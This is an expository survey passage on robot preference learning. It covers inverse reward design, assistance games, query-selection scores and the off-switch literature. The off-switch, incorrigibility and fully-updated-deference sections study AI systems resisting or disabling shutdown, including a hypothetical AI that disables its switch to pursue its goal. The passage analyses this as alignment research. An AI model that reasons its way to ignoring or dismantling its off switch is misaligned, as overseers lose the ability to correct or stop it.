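The most defensible convention is probably to measure value in something that is worth the same to the owner under every hypothesis, perhaps money. If she would pay two francs for route B under H1 and one franc for route A under H2, the original numbers are right, provided a franc is worth the same to her in both cases. That assumption is fairly safe for one person's small errands, but much weaker when the hypotheses describe different people.

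A robot that chooses the route most likely to be best avoids the question of scale, but it would accept a 49% chance of ruining a laptop for a 51% chance of saving a few seconds.

### A written reward as evidence

When an engineer writes a reward function by hand, the robot appears to have no uncertainty about what the engineer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that it should have some. In their example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think about lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. If the robot later encounters lava and follows her reward function literally, it may drive in.

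Inverse reward design treats the written function as evidence about what the designer wants, which the robot has to interpret in the light of where she expected it to work. The response model is a version of the Boltzmann formula:

P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that the written weights produce in the test environment)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get a probability, the robot has to divide by the sum of this quantity over every reward function the designer might have written. Each term in the sum requires solving a planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. In one version, the robot computes how it would behave in the test environment with the written weights, then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

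Suppose an engineer tests the coffee robot in a room without laptops, where every route has a clearance of 1, and gives it the weights (0, 1), which reward only speed. The weights (2, 1) would have produced the same behavior in that room, so her choice is no evidence about how much laptops matter to her, and the robot should keep its prior belief about that.

The robot arrives in a home with a laptop. Under a literal reading, route A is better because it scores 1 and route B scores 0. A cautious robot instead compares each route with what it achieved in the test room, where it had full clearance and full speed. Route A falls short of that by 0 if the true weights are (0, 1) and by 2 if they are (2, 1). Route B falls short by 1 in both cases. The cautious robot therefore takes route B, the longer route, because its worst-case shortfall is smaller.

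The choice of reference point matters here too. If the robot had used the raw rewards, A would have had the better worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points before their main experiment, and the behaviour from the test environment worked best. They warn that the right choice probably depends on the situation.

The experiments used a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. In one version, lava had its own feature, but the designer had no reason to give it a sensible weight. In another, two sensors agreed about everything in training, but lava registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. The hardest version gave the robot 50 raw measurements for each square and no feature for lava. Robots that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst case touched lava much less often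 than robots that took the written reward literally. All the methods did worse when the designer's reward was based on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could easily mistake some of the lava for the target.

The experiments involved no human designers, so they don't show whether the formula describes the mistakes engineers make. The true reward also has to be close to something in the robot's hypothesis space. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of caution also makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including an unexpected pot of gold. They expect the robot will need to use its uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions.

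### Assistance games

Once the robot can ask, wait or watch, its decision is no longer a single choice under fixed uncertainty. Researchers model this situation as an assistance game, which has two players, a person and an assistant. At each step both of them act, the situation changes, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here, s is the current situation, a_H is the person's action and a_R is the assistant's. The reward parameters θ (theta) describe what the person wants, such as the weights (2, 0) or (0, 1). The person knows θ, but the assistant begins with a prior over it and can see only what the person does. The assistant aims to maximise the expected total of the shared reward. Alan Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed it in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

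In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the person acts as if nobody were learning from her. In an assistance game, she also wants the assistant to learn quickly, so she may act in order to teach it. The coffee owner might carry a cup around the laptop in an exaggerated arc, which is awkward but makes her preference clear. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that such teaching can be much more efficient than having the assistant imitate the person. But in one of the settings it studies, the person can use her actions purely as a code, and the result can be arbitrarily bad if the assistant decodes them by a different rule.

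### Why a robot might let itself be switched off

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal while off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to show that uncertainty about the goal can reverse this incentive. In this game, the robot can go ahead with its plan and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to decide whether to switch it off.

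Suppose the coffee robot has set off along route A. As before, the coffee is worth 1, and keeping the laptop safe is worth 2 under H1 and 0 under H2. Carrying on is therefore worth −1 under H1 and 1 under H2, compared with being switched off. Assume for now that the owner always makes the right decision for herself.

| Robot's action | Value under H1 | Value under H2 | Expected value at 0.5 each |
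|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on regardless | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the owner's decision | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Waiting is the best choice because the owner stops the robot only when stopping is better for her. If carrying on is worth U and stopping is worth 0, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the larger of the average of U and 0. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Even if the robot were 99% sure of H2, waiting would be worth 1.98 and carrying on 1.97. The owner's decision tells the robot whether U is above or below zero, and the same logic explains why free information never makes a rational decision worse on average.

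The robot gains from keeping the switch only because the owner's decision to use it reflects what she wants. It would have no such reason to keep a switch that was triggered at random, for instance by lightning.

### An owner who makes mistakes

Real owners sometimes press the wrong button. With β = 1, this owner lets the robot carry on with probability 0.27 under H1 and 0.88 under H2. The expected value of waiting falls from 1 to 0.75, which is still better than the 0.5 from acting without waiting. But if the probability of H1 is below about 0.25, the expected loss from her mistakes exceeds the expected gain from her corrections, and the robot does better by ignoring the switch.

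Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

gain from waiting = σ² × (average slope of the person's response) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot)

The slope measures how strongly her decision depends on what is at stake for her. A steeper slope and greater uncertainty both favour waiting, while a robot that already strongly favours one option loses more from being overruled. A robot with no uncertainty would wait only for a person who never made a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the person first sends the robot information about her preferences. In that model, when people's rationality is limited, the robot does not disable its off switch only if it is uncertain.

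A robot is sometimes right to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. The problem is that the robot uses its own model of a person to judge whether that person can be trusted with the switch.

In the simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the true posterior. Making it more uncertain than its evidence justified gave it a stronger reason to wait, but also made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

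### A robot that is wrong about its own uncertainty

The argument also assumes that the robot's prior and reward function are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a single programming error violates this assumption. In his game, a person's preference θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A bold action is worth 2 − 52θ, so it earns either 2 or −50, and a safe action always earns 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, which makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead. The robot doesn't know this could have happened.

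The faulty robot values the bold action at 2 or 54, both better than 1. If the person tells it to shut down, it treats the order as information about θ, but by its estimates no value of θ makes shutting down the right choice, so it carries on. In 5% of games, a faulty robot meets a person with θ = 1 and loses 50, which reduces the average by 2.5. That is more than any other game could earn, so the person loses on average whatever instructions she gives.

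The coffee robot that had no feature for people would behave the same way. Once the owner has put her laptop away, H1 and H2 both imply that finishing route A is better than losing the coffee. If she then hits the switch to protect the person sitting on the floor, the robot can only interpret this as a mistake.

Carey also considers a robot whose code forces it to obey the shutdown order. In his game, the person can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else, which earns an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the situation where the order would reach it if it can. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve the problem. A large reward makes even a sound robot shut itself down, while a reward that exactly compensates the robot for shutting down fails as soon as it can gain a little by dismantling the switch for parts.

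Carey concludes that designers should look for systems whose shutdown depends on much less than a correct prior and reward function, such as one short piece of verified code. He chose the errors in his games to make his point, so the games can't be used to estimate how often real errors would have this effect. They show that the theorem doesn't protect against an error in its own assumptions. *Human Control* (2023) makes some of those assumptions explicit by proving that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should under four conditions, including that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything the person has observed.

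### Fully updated deference

Even without a programming error, the robot has less reason to defer as it learns. It gains from waiting because the owner's decision might reveal what she wants. After enough answers in favour of H2, the coffee robot expects to learn almost nothing from her and has little reason to keep the switch. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference.

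*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with an AI system whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Its goal depends on a human preference it is unsure of, but that need not make it accept being shut down. It could refuse, find out that the colour is red, and then make red paperclips, which would serve its goal better than a shutdown. The essay argues that the same reasoning applies to a system whose final goal differs from people's real values by only 1% or 0.1%.

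Suppose the coffee robot could similarly disable its switch and then learn from the owner's old messages whether H1 or H2 is true. It would stop under H1 and carry on under H2, for an expected value of 1. That equals the value of waiting for an owner who never errs, and is more than the 0.75 from waiting for one who sometimes does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted this limitation of their game, in which the switch is the robot's only source of information.

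Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper and the founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, gave three replies, which the essay reports:

- The system really would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. It begins with a weak prior over utility functions and converges only gradually.
- Getting a system to search for human values is real progress, even if somebody still has to write the rules for the search. Writing down an algorithm for square roots is far easier than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number.
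- The claim that nobody knows how to make an AI system play an assistance game applies only to systems based on deep learning. Future systems may combine deep learning with more programmable methods, as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, already does by searching through possible moves.

On the second reply, Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, and that finding one would help to build a system that never needs to be stopped. But he argued that if the rule leads to the wrong utility function, the system will still prefer to extract whatever information it needs from people and then act on that function. On the third reply, he agreed that engineers can train systems to pursue precise goals in artificial environments that the engineers fully understand, but he doubted that anybody could use the same methods to specify a goal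 about objects in the outside world.

The dispute depends largely on whether the true utility function is among those the system considers. If it is, and the system also has a sound model of how people behave, deference fades only as the system stops needing correction. A system that doesn't consider the true function will come to defer less even while it still needs correction. The gradual convergence Russell describes offers limited reassurance in that case, because the coffee robot became almost certain of a false hypothesis after only ten answers. A very broad prior would slow this down, but Carey points out that exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible values is intractable, so designers will have to rely on approximations that may introduce their own errors.

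### AssistanceZero: an assistance game with 10^400 goals

Earlier researchers could solve assistance games only when there were fewer than 20 possible goals, according to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025). The game in that paper has more than 10^400. A person builds a house from blocks in a version of the computer game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 spaces, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one. The plans come from houses that people built in an earlier study, split into separate sets for training and testing.

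The first assistant, trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, built almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to leave the blocks alone. Even the best of many variants contributed only about 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero with a neural network that makes four predictions from everything that has happened so far: which actions look promising, how much reward is still to come, what the person will do next, and which type of block belongs in each space. The last prediction is a probability distribution over goals. The program chooses actions to maximise expected reward, by simulating many possible continuations and averaging the reward over that distribution. The scale problem doesn't arise, because a block is worth 1 in every possible house.

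Training also requires a simulated person, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of one. Two pursued the reward almost perfectly, including one that approximated Boltzmann rationality. These two predicted real players' actions badly, finished about 96% of a house in five minutes compared with 42% for real people, and produced the worst assistants. The most useful models combined planning with imitation of five people recorded in 18 building sessions. Most preference learning relies on Boltzmann rationality, and these results are a reason for caution about it, at least for long tasks in which a person takes hundreds of actions.

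The table shows results over 1,000 houses with the best simulated person. One alternative first learned to predict a builder's next action, much as a code-completion tool does. It was then fine-tuned to imitate a human assistant, which corresponds to an early stage in training chatbots.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
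| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Next-action prediction | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, fine-tuned on a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen real people then built a house five times, once for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two blocks from a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero often removed the rest of the extra blocks.

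The comparison with the fine-tuned assistant is weaker than it looks, because that assistant had only nine sessions of a human assistant to imitate. The researchers also didn't compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for chatbots. They considered it hard to apply to a game where a single move is often too small to judge.

The result answers the objection that assistance games are too hard to solve at scale, but the game leaves out the difficulties that Carey and MIRI raise. Each participant copied a blueprint the researchers had supplied, the reward function was exactly right, and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. The assistant also could not ask the builder questions, so it could learn only by watching.

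## Which question is worth asking

A robot could ask far more questions than its owner will answer. The coffee robot could ask about the two routes, the colour of the mug, or two trajectories that differ by a centimetre. It has to score these questions before it hears any answers, using only its current beliefs about the owner and how she responds.

Most scores average over the possible answers, weighting each by its predicted probability. With H1 and H2 at 0.5 each and β = 1, the predicted probability that the answer to "A or B?" is "B" is 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.575, which leaves 0.425 for "A".

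### Three scores for a question

Volume removal measures how much of its current distribution the robot can expect to eliminate. When the robot multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of an answer q, the products add up to P(q) instead of 1, so the answer has removed 1 − P(q) of the total. Averaging over the answers gives

volume removal = sum over answers of P(q) × (1 − P(q))

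For "A or B?" this is 0.575 × 0.425 + 0.425 × 0.575 = 0.49.

Information gain is the expected fall in entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy H of a distribution is the sum of −p log₂ p over its probabilities. It is 1 bit when two hypotheses are equally likely and 0 bits when one hypothesis is certain.

information gain = H(w) − sum over answers of P(q) × H(w | q)

The coffee robot starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. An answer of "B" raises the probability of H1 to 0.77 and leaves 0.785 bits, while an answer of "A" lowers it to 0.14 and leaves 0.585 bits. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.575 × 0.785 + 0.425 × 0.585 = 0.70 bits, so the question removes about 0.30 bits on average.

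Value of information measures how much better the robot's decision will be:

value of information = sum over answers of P(q) × (best expected reward after q) − (best expected reward now)

Without asking, the robot takes route B and expects a reward of 1.00. If the owner says "B", it still takes B, which is now worth 0.766 × 2 = 1.53. If she says "A", route A is worth 0.86 and route B only 0.28, so the robot switches to A. Its expected reward from asking first is

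0.575 × 1.53 + 0.425 × 0.86 = 0.88 + 0.37 = 1.25

The question therefore adds about 0.25 units of reward, and it is worth asking if the owner values the time and patience it takes at less than that. If a unit is worth one franc to her, the limit is 25 centimes. If she never answered by mistake, the question would add 0.5 units.

A question can be informative and still have no value. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the owner prefers the blue mug or the green one, considers both equally likely, and can rely on her to answer correctly. Her answer would give the robot one bit of information, more than three times as much as the question about routes. But if only the blue mug is clean, the robot will use it whatever she says.

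| Question | Volume removal | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A or route B? | 0.49 | 0.30 bits | 0.25 |
| Blue mug or green mug, when only the blue one is clean? | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Route B or an identical route B? | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 |

Value of information is the only one of the three that ranks the question about routes highest. However, it assumes that rewards under H1 and H2 share a scale. If we again triple H2's rewards and divide its β by three, the information gain stays at 0.30 bits, but the value of information rises from 0.25 to 0.48. A robot that maximises information gain can compare questions without assuming a shared scale, but it still faces the problem of scale when deciding whether to ask at all, because someone has to decide how many seconds of the owner's time a bit is worth.

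### From medical interviews to sequences of questions

Decision analysts have calculated the value of information since the 1960s, originally for facts about the world, such as the result of a test. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) applied it to questions about what a person wants. They used data from earlier patients to learn a prior over a patient's utility function, and asked whichever question had the highest value.

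Chajewska and colleagues used prenatal testing as their example. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities, both of which carry a risk of miscarriage, or no test. The best choice depends partly on how she weighs a miscarriage against having a child with Down's syndrome. A conventional interview would take each of the model's 108 outcomes in turn and ask whether she would prefer it to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, changing the odds until her answer changed. Their program could instead move between outcomes and pick the odds that mattered most for the decision. They proved that, if the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable odds are always at a point where two courses of action are equally good, so the program only has to check a limited number of odds.

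After each answer, the program estimates how much utility the woman would lose on average if it stopped and made its recommendation. It stops when the estimate falls below a chosen limit. On 51 utility functions from an earlier study, it needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter limit required 5.9 to 9.0 questions. The first question was typically far from the point where the woman would have been indifferent, which should make it easy to answer. But the program took its answers from the stored utility functions instead of live interviews and treated each one as free of error, so the results don't show how tired or inconsistent real patients would have been.

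The program also considered only one question at a time. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, showed that this can go badly wrong. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of an agent that has to act without seeing the true state of its surroundings. In elicitation the hidden state is the person's utility function, which doesn't change. At each step, the agent either asks a question, paying its cost and updating its belief, or makes a decision and stops. The value V of a belief b is the larger of these two quantities:

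- the best expected reward from deciding now
- the highest value, over all questions, of −cost + γ × (sum over answers of P(q) × V(b after q))

V appears again in the second quantity, so the value of a question includes the value of any later questions. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for slightly less.

In one of Boutilier's examples, a user loves two neighbouring outcomes out of six arranged in a ring, but the agent doesn't know which two. Each loved outcome is worth about 0.95 and each of the others about 0.05. The agent can choose an even gamble between any two neighbours, or a safe seventh outcome worth about 0.75. If it asks about one outcome and learns that the user loves it, two pairs are still possible. The best gamble is then worth 0.95 if the agent guesses the right pair and 0.5 if it doesn't, an average of 0.725, which is still worse than the safe outcome. No single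 answer would change the decision, so an agent that looks only one question ahead takes the safe outcome without asking. Two or three well-chosen questions would identify the pair and secure 0.95, minus 0.02 for each question.

Planning ahead required much more computation. For a problem with only four outcomes and six decisions, calculating an approximate V took more than three hours on a computer of the time, although the program could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. The approximation was also unreliable. Boutilier reports that the program frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

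### Why robots plan one question at a time

The number of possible sequences of questions grows too fast for a robot to check them all. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) chooses each question from 500,000 random pairs of trajectories. To plan two questions ahead, the robot would have to consider two answers to each first question and 500,000 follow-ups to each answer, or about 5 × 10¹¹ combinations. Planning three ahead would take 5 × 10¹⁷. Finding the best sequence is NP-hard in general, so most systems are greedy. They ask whichever question scores highest now, update their belief, and choose again.

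The coffee robot can also miss useful questions if it looks only one step ahead. Suppose the owner has answered "B" twice, which puts H1 at 0.91. If the robot asks again and she says "A", H1 falls to 0.64. The robot would switch routes only below one third, so a third question has no value by itself, and a greedy robot that maximises value of information would not ask it. But a second "A" would bring H1 down to 0.22 and change the decision. A plan to ask a third question, and a fourth only if she answers "A", is worth about 0.02. It uses 1.17 questions on average, so it is worthwhile if the burden of each question is less than about 0.017.

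Information gain doesn't get stuck in the same way, because the third question still yields 0.11 bits. Bıyık and colleagues also derive a guarantee that a greedy robot can collect 95% of the information in the best possible sequence by asking about three times as many questions. Their proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an answer adds less information on average when the robot has already heard others. However, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) write in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that no guarantee is known for this method, citing a later paper by Bıyık and others. The disagreement probably arises because the proof treats the questions as a fixed set, whereas a robot chooses each one after hearing the previous answer. A surprising answer can make the next question more informative. If the coffee robot's third question brings an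 unexpected "A", a fourth yields 0.29 bits, compared with 0.11 for the third.

This matters for deciding when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, and the robot stops when no score is positive. They prove that this rule is optimal, but the proof again compares stopping with a list of questions fixed in advance. If the penalty is 0.12 bits per question, the coffee robot stops before the third question, which yields only 0.11. Yet asking the third question, and a fourth only if the answer is "A", would yield an average of 0.16 bits for an average penalty of 0.14. The loss here is small, and in their simulations the rule stopped at nearly the best moment.

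When a robot learns from both demonstrations and questions, it should collect the demonstrations first. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this order gives the most information. A person giving demonstrations doesn't know what the robot is uncertain about, but the robot can then ask about whatever the demonstrations left unclear.

### Why volume removal can pick two identical trajectories

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues introduced volume removal in 2017 to teach simulated cars from comparisons, and it later became a popular choice. One flaw is that it can score a useless question above a useful one. In the table's small example, comparing route B with itself scores 0.50, slightly more than comparing A with B.

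If the options are identical, the owner picks each with probability 0.5, whatever her preferences are. Either answer therefore removes half of H1's probability and half of H2's. This removes half the total, but once the robot rescales the remainder to add up to 1, both hypotheses have the same probabilities as before. Bıyık and colleagues proved that no question with K options can score above 1 − 1/K, and that K identical trajectories always reach this maximum. They argue that the method had worked in practice only because the search usually failed to find the highest-scoring question. It got stuck at other questions, which were often informative.

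Information gain avoids the problem, which is easiest to see from another way of writing the same quantity:

information gain = H(q) − average over w of H(q | w)

H(q) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. H(q | w) is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her preferences, which comes from the difficulty of the choice. For "A or B?" the robot's uncertainty is 0.98 bits. The remaining uncertainty is 0.53 bits under H1 and 0.84 under H2, and subtracting their average of 0.68 again gives a gain of 0.30 bits. For two identical routes, both terms equal 1 bit and the gain is zero, the lowest possible score. The formula therefore gives higher scores to questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence. It takes about as much computation as volume removal.

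Bıyık and colleagues tested the two methods on people as well as in simulation. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real Fetch robot, which has a wheeled base and one arm. Each person got 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method each question came from. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. Several of the volume-removal questions offered two options that they couldn't tell apart. In the two simulated tasks, participants also watched the behaviour produced by each method's learned reward and significantly preferred the behaviour from information gain.

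These participants expressed their own preferences, although the researchers first had them rank the features to make their answers more consistent. The study is good evidence that information gain is better than volume removal, but it doesn't show that information gain is better than random questions, because no participants received those. When the researchers counted wrong and undecided answers from simulated people, information gain did only slightly better than random questions. Zhou and Biyik's more recent tests with neural reward functions found no significant advantage over random questions.

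The formula also depends on the response model. A robot that overestimates how well a person can judge small differences will still ask her to judge them. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest learning a separate model for each user.

### Several questions in one go

After every answer, a robot has to update its belief and search for the next question while the person waits. It can save time by preparing a batch of questions. The ten highest-scoring questions are often nearly the same, so asking all of them can yield much less information than their scores add up to. If the coffee robot puts "A or B?" into a batch twice, the first copy yields 0.30 bits and the second adds only 0.19, assuming the owner thinks about the question afresh each time.

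*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* therefore selects informative questions that differ from each other. One of its methods uses a determinantal point process, a form of random selection that rarely picks similar items together. Bıyık and colleagues note that such batch methods work with information gain as well as volume removal. However, within a batch, the robot can't use the first answer to improve the second question. If the owner's reply about the laptop made half of the remaining questions pointless, she would still have to answer them.

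### Learning only what changes behaviour

Calculating the value of information requires a particular decision that the answer could improve. However, a household robot may be learning a reward function for hundreds of errands, most of which nobody has thought of yet. Information gain applies more widely, but it counts every difference between reward functions as worth resolving. If the weights (2, 0) and (1.5, 0) both send the robot along route B, it may not matter which is right.

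Ellis and colleagues propose a score between the two. The designer supplies a function f that measures how similar two reward functions are in the respects that matter, such as whether they rank trajectories in the same order. The robot then asks the question with the highest

score = sum over answers of P(q) × (average of f(w, w′) after q)

where w and w′ are two reward functions drawn independently from the posterior. One of them stands in for the reward the robot might learn and the other for the unknown true reward. Once all the plausible reward functions behave alike, the score can't improve and there is nothing left to ask. Reward functions that are alike in this sense are behaviourally equivalent. Information gain turns out to be a special case, for a particular choice of f.

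In the coffee example, let f be 1 if two hypotheses favour the same route and 0 if they don't. Before the robot asks anything, two hypotheses drawn at random agree with probability 0.5. Asking "A or B?" raises the expected agreement to 0.69. The question about the mug leaves it at 0.5 because mug colour doesn't affect the route, so this robot wouldn't ask it.

An earlier method, published by Nils Wilde and colleagues in 2020, looks for two plausible reward functions where mistaking one for the other would lead to poor behavior, and shows the person the best trajectory under each. Ellis and colleagues note that this requires finding the best trajectory for any given reward function, which can be slow. Their method only has to compare reward functions and predict answers, using a single set of posterior samples for each question.

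They tested it on cases where a robot learns in one setting and works in another:

- In an artificial task with 15 features, the values of ten features followed a different pattern after training.
- In a simulated feeding task, the robot learned where to hold a spoon with one type of arm and then had to apply this to another type.
- In a writing task, the program learned to judge the quality of comments from a Reddit forum on pet health and then had to judge comments from a forum on philosophy.

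The new scores led to better reward functions than information gain in all three tasks, by up to 85% according to the paper. The choice of f didn't always have the expected effect. In the writing task, the version built to predict answers eventually did best even on the measure that another version was designed to maximise. All the answers were simulated. People wrote the Reddit comments, but the judgments of their quality came from 50 randomly generated sets of weights, and about 95% of the simulated answers agreed with the true reward. The experiments show that the method chooses better questions for someone who fits the response model, but they didn't test whether a real person would find those questions easier or whether the robot would learn more from her answers.

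### Designing the scene as well as the trajectories

So far the robot has chosen which trajectories to compare in a given room, but some rooms don't allow a good question. If the laptop and the phone lie side by side, as in one round of the FLEX simulation, no comparison of routes can show which of them the owner cares about. In simulation, the robot can move the two objects before it asks.

Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *CRED*, have the robot design the scene and the trajectories together:

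1. Propose a scene, such as an arrangement of objects on a table.
2. Draw many sets of weights from the current belief and keep a few that differ widely.
3. For each of these, work out the best trajectory in that scene, as if those weights were the true ones.
4. Calculate the information gain for every pair of these trajectories and keep the best pair.
5. Use the results so far to predict which other scenes might score well, and repeat from step 1.

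The robot then shows the person the best pair it has found, in the scene that it designed for them.

Changing the scene can make a question more informative even when the features are the same. Suppose the coffee robot asks about an imagined room where the detour adds twice as much delay, so that route A earns 2 under H2 instead of 1. An owner who cares about speed would then pick A with probability 0.88 instead of 0.73, and the question would yield 0.47 bits instead of 0.30. This assumes the reward is linear, so that twice the delay is exactly twice as bad. If the owner doesn't mind a short wait but hates a long one, her answer about the imagined room could mislead the robot about the real one.

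The three simulated tasks were landing a spacecraft, delivering food through streets with different surfaces, and carrying coffee across a table that held fruit, a laptop, a phone, glasses, headphones, a camera and a piggy bank. Tung and colleagues measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards for ten simulated users. CRED reached 0.998 for the spacecraft, 0.906 for the deliveries and 0.979 for the coffee. Removing either the scene design or the comparison of rival weights worsened the results or slowed the learning. Choosing scenes at random was usually worse too, but in the delivery task, random scenes combined with random trajectories were competitive with CRED.

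Twenty-five people then tried the coffee and delivery tasks, answering six questions for each method. One baseline combined random trajectories with random scenes. The other compared variations on the best behaviour under the robot's average belief.

| Median result with people | CRED | Random scenes and trajectories | Variations on the average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the assigned reward, coffee | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
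| Correlation with the assigned reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED's lead was statistically significant in every comparison except accuracy on the coffee task against random scenes and trajectories. Participants also reported less mental effort with CRED. The delivery task shows why tests with people are necessary. Random questions had worked well on that task with simulated users, who can compare any two trajectories, even strange ones. Real people found strange trajectories harder to interpret, and the robot learned less from their answers.

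As in the FLEX study, Tung and colleagues told participants what to want: to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt. This gave the researchers a true reward to compare against, but the study therefore measured how well people could convey an instruction. Someone with a half-formed preference about her own laptop might find it much harder to judge an imaginary table. The method also needs a lot of computation, because each proposed scene requires a new set of trajectories.

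### When the robot can't predict what it is offering

A robot arm can calculate its path past a laptop before asking someone about that path, but an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk, can't calculate in advance how a new setting will affect her effort or comfort. She has to try it. The exoskeleton is therefore uncertain about both how its settings affect her and which effects she prefers. A question that looks informative may turn out to compare different effects from the ones it expected.

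Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, published in September, address this with a method called boundary lookahead. The robot maintains one model that predicts effects from settings and another that predicts preferences from effects. In each trial, the person compares a new setting with the previous one. To choose the new setting, the robot first collects a set of target settings that it can't yet confidently rank above or below the previous one. These lie near the boundary between what she would accept and what she would reject. For each candidate setting, it imagines the effects and the answer it might observe, updates both models accordingly, and calculates

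score = (uncertainty about the targets now) − (expected uncertainty about the targets after the trial)

Here "uncertainty" means the average information that a comparison with each target would still provide. Measuring it across the whole set, instead of at the candidate alone, favours trials that also teach the robot about settings the person hasn't tried. The method is still greedy, meaning it plans only one trial ahead.

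Park and Collins simulated 30 users, each with eight effects that might matter to them. They counted how many comparisons the robot needed before it mispredicted only 10% of preferences on new pairs.

| Way of choosing trials | Comparisons needed for 10% error |
|---|---|
| At random | 958 |
| Information gain | 563 |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 |

At two minutes per trial, boundary lookahead would save about 18 hours compared with random trials but would still take almost 14. The total depends heavily on how fine the distinctions are. When the test left out pairs that the user valued almost equally, about 50 comparisons were enough.

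Ordinary information gain was less dependable. With the largest number of effects tested, it needed more comparisons than random trials, while boundary lookahead kept its advantage. Park and Collins suggest that information gain favored regions where the robot's guesses disagreed wildly because it had hardly any data. But when the robot finally had to choose the best setting from the full range, the two methods did about equally well. Boundary lookahead did better only when new restrictions ruled out some settings and the robot had to choose again, as it might after a change of device.

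No person has yet worn a device controlled by this method, and all of these figures come from simulated answers. The simulations included noise and users who gradually adapted to the device. Prediction error rose sharply when the robot lacked some of the effects that mattered to the user, even though it chose its questions in the same way, while irrelevant effects did much less harm.

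## What form the question should take

Nearly all the questions so far have been choices between two trajectories. The coffee robot could also ask its owner what risk she would take with her laptop, have her rank several routes, let her guide the arm herself, or ask directly whether the laptop matters. These formats differ widely in how much each response reveals and how much effort it takes the owner.

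| Format | What one response can reveal | What the person has to do | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | The utility of one outcome | Weigh an imaginary risk | People distort probabilities |
| Trade-off question | The exchange rate between two features | Name an amount | The amount may contradict her own choices |
| Pairwise comparison | At most one bit | Watch two trajectories and pick one | The two may look alike |
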